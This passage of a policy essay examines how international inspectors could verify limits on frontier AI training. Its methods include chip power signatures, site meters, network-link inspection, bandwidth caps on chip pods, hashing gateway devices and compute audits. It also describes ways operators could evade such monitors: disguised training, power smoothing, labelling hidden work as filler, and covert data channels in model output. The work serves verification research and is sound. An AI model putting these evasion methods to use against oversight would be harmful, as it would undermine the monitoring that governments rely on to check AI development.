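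Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about physical access, and argue that it can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspectors might need to enter many sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state trying to break an agreement could easily pay 30% more to split 100,000 H100s between 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, so a site like this would not stand out.

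In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that training across many sites loses almost no efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. One of their schemes would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and check its results in a separate facility that both sides trust, instead of relying mainly on visiting inspectors. They judge that rules on data center computing aren't verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

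Scher and Thiergart's optimism is most convincing for locating chips, while Harack and colleagues are mostly concerned with what the chips compute, so they disagree less than it seems. Baker and colleagues are also cautious about determining what chips compute, and expect that states could probably get around monitoring on or near the chips until the technology improves.

The history of nuclear inspections supports using more than site visits. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems that states had widely adopted. An earlier IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Under the stronger agreements, the IAEA can inspect nearly any location in a country, not just declared sites.

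A right to inspect suspicious places is only useful if someone invokes it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied data on 33 arms-control treaties, write that states tend not to request such challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Their design would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use site visits to investigate anything odd.

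Inspectors could also learn more from each visit if developers had to make more detailed declarations, an idea borrowed from arms control. Baker gives the example of a state that reports how many missiles it has. An inspector would need to know about many bases to prove a reported total false, but if the state reports the number at each base, a wrong number at one base is enough. A developer's statement that it is doing no frontier training is like the total, because a visit to one site can seldom contradict it. If the developer instead had to declare every job at every site, with the chips, the model and any partner sites involved, an inspector who found one undeclared job would prove the company-wide declaration false.

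## Telling training from other work

To find an undeclared job, an inspector has to know what a group of chips is doing, which is hard to tell from the hardware. The same GPUs can pre-train a model one week, produce rollouts the next, and then generate synthetic training data or serve users.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) is an early proposal for cloud companies to classify their customers' work. Its simplest method uses only the number and type of chips a customer has. This can rule out customers with too few chips for a frontier training run, but it can't distinguish a company training on 100,000 chips from one using them to run a popular chatbot.

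Inspectors would therefore need evidence of the work itself. They could look at how the site's power use varies over time, the traffic between chips, the contents of the chips' memory, and the operator's job logs. They could also check the logs by re-running a sample of the declared work.

### Signals from individual chips

Inference needs only the forward pass of a training step, in which the model makes its predictions. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and an optimizer update to change the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update distinguishes training most clearly. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

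Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. An operator can't fake the probe's readings in software, but someone has to install the probes inside the data center and guard them.

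*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses only the sensors built into Nvidia's chips, reading power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second. Its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. However, an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware to protect them.

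Traffic between chips is another clue, because chips that train together have to exchange results in regular patterns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests measuring these patterns on the chips or at network switches. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with several GPUs (eight at most), and they attribute this partly to the traffic.

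Both teams also tried to fool their own classifiers. Against the hardest disguises, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%, but rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for detecting the optimizer's dip in power. Their disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. A government with a large budget might find better disguises.

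Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. At that rate, a site using 100,000 chips only to serve users would have about 3,000 flagged at any moment. Inspectors could ignore brief alarms, but they would still struggle to notice a training run on a few thousand chips.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach, which checks whether a chip is doing its declared work:

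1. The inspector records the chip's current while it does each kind of declared work.
2. Software learns what those recordings have in common.
3. The software monitors the chip and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive readings look different.

The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid in ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is a very good result for one GPU running a small model, but 100,000 GPUs with the same false alarm rate would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. An alarm also doesn't mean the chip is training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm stayed on almost the whole time.

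The recordings of declared work are the weak point, because an operator who secretly trains while the inspector is making them can cause the monitor to treat training as declared work. In one test, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training when training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run some known training to check that the monitor still detects it.

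Memory contents can provide stronger evidence. At 16 bits per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up about 4 terabytes, while training it requires 32 terabytes. But serving software also fills memory with users' conversations, so inspectors would have to look at what is stored as well as how much. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared job.

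Job logs are the cheapest evidence, and the least reliable when taken alone, because the operator writes them.

### Power readings for a whole site

A meter on a site's main power supply is much easier to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training with such a meter. In synchronous training, all the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. When thousands of chips do this together, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each step. Inference has no such shared pattern. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips serving users as switching rapidly between reading prompts, generating text and waiting.

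The speed of training drifts, so the team's software has to follow a rhythm that changes. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j \;-\; \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency band the path uses in frame $j$, and $L_j$ is how far that band stands out from the others. The second sum penalizes jumps between bands, because a training run changes speed gradually. If $V$ is above a threshold, the software reports training.

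This software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the software detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model.

However, all the power readings were simulated, because the team had no measurements from a real site. The software also searches only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, so it would miss the 2-trillion-parameter run in the earlier example, which has a 5-second step, or 0.2 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues say longer frames would let the software search for slower rhythms. Splitting a run with DiLoCo wouldn't necessarily remove the rhythm, because each site still trains in ordinary steps between synchronizations.

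### How Fairwater smooths its power

The power swings that could help inspectors are a problem for the electrical grid, so companies are trying to remove them. Microsoft says that at Fairwater, software gives the chips extra work during quiet periods, the GPUs limit their own power, and on-site energy storage masks the remaining swings. Microsoft says the purpose is to keep the grid stable, but these measures also weaken the pattern that an outside observer would look for.

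The storage probably matters most. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with the dips in power partly or wholly filled in, their software still detected every run. They didn't simulate storage big enough to flatten the load, but they expect it would erase the signal at the site's main meter. They propose putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either way, the inspector needs access to equipment inside the site.

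Other operators are smoothing their power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes "gap filling" software that users of a region-wide training cluster can turn on with a single setting. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), Nvidia offers a "power burner" mode that prevents a sudden drop in demand when a job ends. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that makes power swings look gradual from outside. With such a supply, a meter would have to be inside the rack to be useful.

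Grid operators may also start to require data centers to smooth their power draw. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to connection requirements that limit how much a data center's demand can oscillate. If every large site has to meet them, a smooth power draw won't be a sign that a site is hiding something.

The filler work also complicates compute accounting. It uses chip time and electricity without training a model or serving users, so an operator could claim that hidden training was filler. Inspectors would have to ask operators to declare their filler work as well.

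Even without smoothing, a power meter is a poor way to measure how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy a site uses into three parts:

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

The declared work consists of $C_d$ operations that use $r_d$ joules each, the hidden work consists of $C_h$ operations that use $r_h$ joules each, and $E_0$ is the energy used by overheads such as cooling. The meter measures only the total, $E$. The operator can change the energy used per operation by choosing a different number format or clock speed, and so could do the declared work more efficiently than the inspector expects and use the saved energy for hidden work.

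Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the most work the chips could have done in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a faster format. The worst case may not be achievable in practice, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that maximum. Under the assumptions most favorable to the inspector, the limit fell to 0.059.

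If this lowest figure also applied to the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, a power meter could miss about $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ of the roughly $7.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations its chips could perform in 90 days at full speed. That is less than half of the $10^{26}$ cap, but the missed operations at three such sites could together exceed it.

### Reinforcement learning at many sites

The detection methods above look for chips that update a model. In RL, many of the chips involved never do this. One cycle of RL spread across several sites works as follows:

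1. A central group of chips, the learner, sends the model's current parameters, or weights, to the rollout sites.
2. Each rollout site receives tasks and produces several attempts at each.
3. Scoring takes place either at the rollout site or near the learner.
4. The rollout sites send the attempts and any scores to the learner.
5. The learner updates the weights, and the next cycle begins.

Most of the data travels from the learner to the rollout sites. Sending a full copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model takes 32 terabits. Sending back 10,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, at 8 bytes per token, would take about 13 gigabits, or 2,500 times less. *LlamaRL* (2025) identifies sending the updated weights as a bottleneck in large-scale RL.

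Developers have already trained models this way over ordinary internet connections. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a 2025 run in which the startup Prime Intellect used RL to train a 32-billion-parameter model, small by frontier standards, at locations far apart. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to the rollout machines took an average of 14 minutes per round, a rate of about 0.6 Gbit/s.

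Newer methods send much less data. Each RL update is so small that most weights stay the same after rounding to 16 bits, so the learner can send only the ones that changed. *AuroraRL* (2026) puts the share that changes at about 1% per step. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, that would be 20 billion weights, each needing 6 bytes for its new value and position. A 64 Gbit/s link could send them in 15 seconds, compared with 500 seconds for the whole model. Nobody has shown that the 1% figure holds for a model this large.

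Rollout sites also don't always need the learner's latest weights. In AuroraRL, they can work with weights that are one step old while the next update is on its way. Longer delays make learning less stable because the attempts come from a model that differs more from the current one. *GEPO* (2025) presents an algorithm that reduces this problem for training over slow connections.

Rollout machines can also join during a run. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system in which new machines download the latest weights and start work without making the others wait. AuroraRL uses machines in several regions or from several cloud providers.

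The table shows what an inspector would expect to find at three kinds of site.

| Evidence | Learner | Rollouts only | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer updates | Yes | No | No |
| Optimizer's working data in memory | Yes | No | No |
| Changes to the weights | Every step | Each time the learner sends an update | When the company changes its product |
| Data received | Attempts and scores | Tasks and new weights | Users' requests |
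| Data sent | New weights | Attempts, perhaps with scores | Answers |

A site that produces only rollouts therefore closely resembles one that serves users. A classifier that labeled its work as inference would be right, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't reveal that the work is part of training. The best clue is probably how often the weights change, since a company that only serves customers has little reason to replace its model every few minutes. Repeated attempts at the same task would be another clue, but producing synthetic data can look similar. An inspector needs access to the model or its inputs to see either clue.

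Rollouts can use a large share of a run's chips. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes six FLOP per parameter, while generating one takes about two because it needs only a forward pass. If the learner trains on every token once, rollouts account for a quarter of the run's total FLOP. Their share of chip time can be much larger, because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text. If the rollout chips reached 10% of their peak speed and the learner's chips 40%, rollouts would use 57% of the chip time. In that case, an inspector who visited only the learner would miss more than half of the run's chips.

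### Checking that declared work is real

If inspectors can't identify the work from the chips' signals, the developer can declare every job and let inspectors test the declarations. For a training job, the developer would first commit to a record of the run. Inspectors would then pick random steps, re-run each one from the model saved before it, and compare the results with the record.

As with sampling chips, a few random checks can be enough. If 5% of the declared steps are false, checking 59 steps at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. One step of the earlier 2-trillion-parameter run, with a batch of 60 million tokens, takes about $7.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization could repeat it in half an hour, so all 59 checks would take about 30 hours.

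Saving the model often enough may be the greater burden. Each saved state takes up about 32 terabytes, so saving all 172,000 steps would take 5.5 million terabytes. Saving only every hundredth step would reduce this to 55,000 terabytes, but inspectors would usually have to repeat many steps to reach the one they chose, and the 59 checks would then take about two months. Developers who avoid regular saved copies, as Google's Gemini team did, would also have to change how they train.

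Re-running a declared job can show that it was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-running with sensors such as power meters, and check that the declared jobs add up to all the computing the site seems to have done. A developer could still write code or choose data specifically to fool the re-run, which they list as an unsolved problem.

To check rollouts, inspectors could give the same model the same tasks and compare the attempts. Results can vary slightly between runs, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this. A match would confirm which model produced an attempt, but not whether a learner later trained on it.

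*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to make that connection. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would issue "receipts" recording what data the chip processed and how. Linked together, the receipts could show how a finished model was made, including which rollouts went into it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But in 2026, Ansari still described the framework as at an early design stage.

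Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Re-running a job exposes the model, code and training data. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a trusted data center, but they call such a facility "a tall order". Receipts could reveal less if the secure processors checked them automatically and reported only the conclusion. When automatic checking isn't possible, inspectors would have to read the receipts themselves, which exposes more.

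Power readings can also reveal secrets, though they seem less intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Slower readings, like the once-a-second figures that Rahman and Tajdari used, should reveal less. The fast readings that help reveal disguised training might also help someone copy a model, so inspectors and developers would have to agree on how much detail the sensors could record.

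### What "training has stopped" could mean at a mixed-use site

A hypothetical site has 100,000 chips. Of these, 10,000 update the model's weights in a reinforcement learning (RL) run, 30,000 produce rollouts for that run, and 60,000 serve users. The developer announces that training has stopped.

On the narrowest reading, no chip at the site is updating a model any more. The learner's 10,000 chips have switched to other work or gone idle, and the other 90,000 can carry on as before. Inspectors with trusted sensors on the chips would have a reasonable chance of confirming this. But the 30,000 rollout chips could start supplying a learner at another site, or keep producing attempts for later use. Attempts become less useful for RL as the model changes, but the developer could still use the best ones as ordinary training data.

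A broader reading is that no chip at the site is contributing to training, so the rollout chips and any that produce synthetic data would also have to stop. This is much harder to check, because a classifier would label their work as inference both before and after the pause. "Contributing" is also hard to define. If a company saves its users' conversations and trains on them next year, the chips that served those users have contributed to training.

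The developer might also mean that only certain runs have stopped. OpenAI's first pause of RL training in 2026, for instance, left smaller-scale training running. Permitted training can draw power in the same pattern as prohibited training, so inspectors would need to know which model the chips were updating and how large the run was.

None of these readings guarantees that the developer's AI systems stop becoming more capable. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model can perform better when it has more computing power to answer a question, for example by reasoning for longer or making repeated attempts. The 40,000 chips freed by the pause could supply that computing power.

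An agreement could make a pause easier to check by requiring the weights of every large model at the site to stay the same. Inspectors could take a hash of each model at the start of the pause and compare it with later hashes, without reading the weights. Ordinary RL couldn't continue for long at a rollout site under this rule, because the site needs new weights after each update. The developer could still serve users and produce synthetic data, but it couldn't release improved models during the pause. Inspectors would also need to be sure they had found every model on the chips.

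## Inspecting and limiting the links between sites

Sites that pre-train a model together have to exchange gradients, and a site that produces rollouts has to keep receiving new weights. This data has to travel over a connection between the sites. An inspector could examine that connection for evidence of a joint run, and an agreement could limit the connection to prevent one.

### What training looks like on a link

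When the two sites in the earlier example synchronize at every step, each one computes for five seconds, sends 32 terabits, receives 32 terabits, and starts again. This adds up to about 66,000 terabytes a day in each direction. An inspector who assumes 16 bits per value can also calculate the size of the model from the size of one exchange.

Researchers have measured this rhythm inside data centers. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that chips training a 145-billion-parameter model followed a regular "On-Off" pattern, sending data during the "on" periods and computing during the "off" periods. *HyGra* (2026) also describes training traffic as periodic. Ordinary cloud traffic is smoother. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), it is predictable in aggregate but random in its details, whereas training traffic is predictable at both levels.

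When chips exchange gradients, they all wait for the slowest one, so a healthy machine either sends at full speed or sends nothing. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes switches that record this pattern in microsecond detail, which network engineers already use to find faulty machines. An inspector could use the same readings to recognize training.

None of these measurements comes from a link between distant sites, where the pattern could look different. For instance, if the exchange overlaps with computing, the link in the example carries a nearly constant 6.4 Tbit/s and the pauses disappear. But the total volume and the balance between the two directions stay the same.

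DiLoCo removes most of the traffic between sites. If the sites synchronize every 100 steps, each sends about 660 terabytes a day, in bursts of 4 terabytes roughly nine minutes apart. If they send the model in pieces, the bursts merge into a steady flow of about 64 Gbit/s, which a large company might also produce by copying customers' files between regions. The direction of the traffic is still a clue, because training sends similar amounts both ways, while a backup mostly travels one way. This clue is weak on a busy link, though, and it doesn't help with RL, where the traffic is also mostly one-way.

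### Dedicated fiber and shared networks

What an inspector can learn from a link also depends on what else it carries. AI data centers usually have two networks. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes a frontend network, which carries datasets, saved copies of models, logs and management traffic, and a backend network, which carries the exchanges between chips during training. The network equipment company 1Finity makes a similar distinction for long-distance links in its slides (2026). Ordinary links between data centers are for disaster recovery, copying stored data and moving workloads, while links for what the company calls "scale across" extend the backend network to another site so that both can train together. An inspector who found a backend network leaving the campus would have good evidence that the sites were designed for joint training, but not that they were training together.

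Dedicated fiber is the easiest kind to inspect. Inspectors can trace the cable out of the building, count the fiber pairs that have equipment attached, and read the capacity of that equipment. The synchronous example, at 130 Tbit/s, would need three pairs. If only one had equipment attached, inspectors could rule out that version of the run, but not a version that keeps computing during the exchange. Tracing the cable also lets them find the other site, which is very hard to do from the chips. They can use a meter to measure how much data the link carries. Microsoft's AI WAN appears to be a dedicated fiber network.

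Shared networks are much harder to inspect. *Zephyrus* (Xu, Chen et al., 2025) describes gateways at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that handle many kinds of business traffic at petabit scale. On a network carrying one petabit per second, the synchronous run would be 13% of the traffic, but the 64 Gbit/s version would be about 0.006%. A company can also lease capacity on a cable that a telecom operator shares among many customers. An inspector who followed that cable would reach the operator's building and would need the operator's records to trace the link further.

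Metering each transfer separately would let inspectors pick out the traffic between AI chips at different sites. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026) presents a tool that records the addresses, size and timing of every completed transfer without measurably slowing the network. However, the tool was tested inside a data center, and it runs as software on the operator's own machines, so inspectors would need a way to check that the records were complete and unaltered.

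### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose such a record. They would put a "Secure Gateway Device" on every connection between a cluster and the outside world. The device would give inspectors hashes of everything that passes through, and the operator would keep the data itself. It would work like this:

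1. The operator's equipment decrypts incoming traffic before it reaches the device. Outgoing traffic passes through the device before encryption.
2. The device overwrites parts of each data packet's label that a sender could use to hide a message, such as port numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. The device calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who record when they arrive.
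4. The operator stores the original contents, along with a record of which jobs produced them.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which recalculates the hashes and re-runs the work to check that it produces the same output.

If the operator alters or deletes a record after the device has hashed it, they can't produce data that matches the hash. Random checks are enough here too. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

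The harder problem is tampering with the device, since each side has reason to fear that the other has built something into the device's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite research that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a capable adversary, so their design doesn't rely on any processor that both sides have to trust. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, divide the light in the fibers and give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else, and the inspectors can check that the operator hasn't changed the hashes on the way. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

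For a run divided between sites, hashes recorded by a device on the link would be much better evidence than a visit. The gradients or model updates would have to pass through the device, and if the inspectors picked the hashes of that traffic, the operator would have to explain it months later. The hashes also cover the time between visits.

But nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a Python simulation that processed about 39 Mbit/s, but a single connection at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 Gbit/s, over 2,500 times faster. They argue that the parts already exist. Stock exchanges, for example, use similar hardware to record trades at full network speed. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

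The team estimates that the operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster that serves customers would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce the storage cost. Training across sites produces far more data. In the synchronous example, each site sends and receives about 132 petabytes a day, so it would fill the same drives in under ten days. Instead of storing the gradients, the operator could try to recreate them when challenged, but a single rounding difference would give a different hash. The design therefore suits an agreement that bans training across sites better than one that permits it and tries to measure it.

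Some hidden information could still get through. The largest remaining source is small variations in the text a model produces, which the re-run can't fully check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, these variations could carry around 40 Mbit/s out of a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is 1,600 times less than the 64 Gbit/s in the DiLoCo example, but it would be enough to send out a finished model within days. They leave hidden communication into the data center for later work.

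The design also depends on the device being on the only route out of the cluster, which inspectors would have to establish by monitoring the building. If a developer has a second, undeclared cluster, the device can record data sent to it from the first, but not what the second cluster does alone.

### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Capping bandwidth is simpler than recording traffic, which leaves an inspector with a lot to check. With a cap, an operator can show that chips aren't part of a large run by showing that their connections are too slow for one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center's chips into "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside it. They want the cap to make a large training run about 100 times slower.

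One proposed design uses special network equipment with a physical switch that limits the link to one of two speeds, for example 400 Gbit/s or 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors check the switches and cables during random visits, and cameras monitor them between visits. Nobody has to read the developer's code or look at its models.

This works because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate when they serve users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that each copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would have to exchange on the order of 100 gigabytes per second with the others during training. They estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving users needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second for the text going in and out.

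A cap on every pod would let an inspector draw a conclusion about the chips without knowing anything about other sites, which most of the evidence at a site does not allow. If no pod can exchange updates fast enough, none can usefully join a large run, whether the other chips are in the next room or another country. A cap on the link between two campuses would be weaker, since each campus could still train a model alone.

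Each pod could still train a model by itself. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would perform about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 90 days. That is far less than a frontier run uses, but 40 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, tested the idea in July 2026. They connected two machines, each with two A100 GPUs, at 100 Gbit/s and installed software that reported the traffic between them every 15 seconds. They trained two small language models and ran existing models that produce text, images and video. They also trained one of the language models with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps, to see whether their alerts would detect it.

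| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second on average |
| DiLoCo training | Usually none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Producing images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Producing text | About 10 KB per second on average |

The proposed limit of 1 MB per second (8 Mbit/s) is above the traffic from all the permitted work tested and far below the traffic from training. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its peaks were still high enough to set off the alerts.

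The experiment measured traffic, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't report how long a training run took under the limit. They write that 1 MB per second would prevent training in a reasonable time, and they give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of a sensible limit's effect. Their figures support this for ordinary training, where sending 10 terabytes takes about 83 minutes at 2 GB per second and about 116 days at 1 MB per second. The limit would slow DiLoCo much less, because DiLoCo had only a hundredth as much data to send.

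Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype also wouldn't stop a dishonest operator, because the operator controls the software that measures the traffic. They call this version "trivially spoofable" and think companies could adopt it voluntarily at first, with secure hardware to follow. They cite a separate 2026 prototype, by Amodo, that limits bandwidth with dedicated network processors.

### What a cap costs legitimate users

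The biggest inconvenience is loading a model. The 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 4 terabytes, which would take 46 days to enter a pod at 1 MB per second but 80 seconds at 400 Gbit/s. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch a pod to the fast setting occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin instead suggest having a server that the inspectors trust check the model and then pass it to the pod.

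The right limit also depends on the size of the pod and what it produces. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 need 1.4 MB per second, which is more than the limit they tested and over ten times the 1 Mbit/s in Scher and Thiergart's example. One small machine generating images came close to the tested limit with only one request every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect operators and inspectors to negotiate a higher limit when an operator can show it needs one.

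Operators might have to change their software too. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that 256 GPUs send users about 96 MB per second, almost all of it formatting that surrounds each token. The tokens alone, at two bytes each, would need less than 1 MB per second. An operator could add the formatting outside the pod, but would have to rebuild part of a working service to do so. Large services also move the stored context of users' conversations between machines, which neither of the small inference machines had to do.

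### Low-communication training and the defenders' reply

The main objection to bandwidth caps is that training methods need less and less communication. Ansari quotes a warning that the long-term usefulness of such limits is "increasingly questionable" for this reason. He rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits on outside equipment as achievable in the near term. In April 2026, he found no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while allowing other legitimate large-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart accept that advances in distributed training may make their approach ineffective.

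Defenders of the caps reply that training needs so much more bandwidth than inference that the caps would still work even if training came to need much less. The proposed limit of 1 MB per second is about 3,000 times lower than the 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's original definition of a cluster, and at least 250 times lower than the bandwidth Google reported for training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions. At that limit, one exchange for the 2-trillion-parameter model would take 46 days, while pods that synchronized only every 100 steps would compute for about eight minutes between exchanges. A pod of 128 H100s also has only about 10 terabytes of memory, which is enough to run this model but less than a third of what it takes to train it.

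The arithmetic is convincing for very large models trained with methods published so far. The margin is smaller for smaller models, which have less to exchange. The experimental evidence is thin, since it comes from four GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter model and one basic version of DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether a dangerous run could work with much less traffic.

RL is a separate gap in the evidence, because so much of its computation is inference. A cap would still slow the delivery of new weights to rollout pods. If 1% of the 2-trillion-parameter model's weights changed at each step, as one method assumes, sending an update at 1 MB per second would take about 33 hours. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test RL or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights, and they warn that caps may not be effective against either.

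I think caps are worth developing for an agreement that might be needed soon, because they rely mostly on existing equipment and reveal little about a developer's work. The limits would need regular review as training methods improved. Compliance would need constant monitoring, because an operator breaking the agreement could quickly restore the fast connections.

### What a hyperscaler would have to accept

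A company such as Google or Microsoft would have to let inspectors put equipment on networks that also carry its customers' traffic. The equipment would be cheap. Cankaya estimates that recording devices at the edge of a data center with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the price of xAI's Colossus 1. Those devices could handle 60 Tbit/s, a hundred times the expected customer traffic. At the same rate, devices for a 130 Tbit/s training link would cost about $2 million. Recording traffic between the chips inside a data center would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the cost of the facility, and would probably have to rely on random samples.

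Customers' data is likely to be a bigger obstacle. The gateway device works best where the traffic is unencrypted, and the operator has to keep everything that passes through it for as long as the agreement requires. Inspectors would see only hashes, but the operator might be storing conversations and files that its customers expect it to delete. Cankaya notes that the law on keeping such data varies from case to case. Some customers may use secure hardware that hides the encryption keys even from the operator, so the operator couldn't supply the original data when challenged.

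Hashes can also reveal what was sent. If each hash covers a single token, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and match them against the recorded hashes to read the conversation. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together. Simple traffic meters don't have this problem, though the volume and timing of the traffic could still reveal something about a company's models.

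Reliability is another concern, because every request would depend on the new devices. A group of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day by Cankaya's estimate, so an operator would want backups for each device. The devices would also delay traffic by about 10 to 100 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would hardly notice, but other cloud customers might, because some pay for fast connections.

A hyperscaler could avoid many of these problems by separating its networks. If AI chips reached other sites only through dedicated fiber, inspectors could meter that fiber and leave the rest of the company's traffic alone. Cankaya also favors physical separation because it leaves fewer paths to monitor. But the company could no longer send AI work over whichever network had spare capacity. Inspectors would also have to confirm at every site that the AI chips had no connection to the customer network, because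 even a small share of that network's capacity could carry the updates for a DiLoCo run.

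## Checking the whole company instead of the site

Meters on the links between sites are useful only if inspectors know the sites exist. The main alternative to judging each site separately is to audit a developer's whole supply of computing, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Inspectors would ask what all the chips did over some period, and whether the unaccounted chip time is enough to hide a frontier training run.

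Checking a whole company means accounting for all of its compute. Baker and colleagues would have organizations declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. Declarations about use are much more sensitive because they include models, code and data, so the researchers want technology that can check these declarations without exposing their contents. A list of sites reveals less, and there is a precedent for sharing one, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

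An audit covering 90 days could work like this:

1. The developer lists every site where it uses chips, with the number and type of chips and their owner.
2. Inspectors multiply the chips at each site by the hours in the period to get the available chip-hours.
3. The developer assigns those chip-hours to jobs, such as a training run, customer service, experiments, repairs or idle time. A job that uses several sites has the same name in each site's account.
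4. Inspectors test a random sample of the entries, for instance by re-running some of the declared work.
5. They add up the hours they couldn't confirm at all the sites and investigate the largest gaps.

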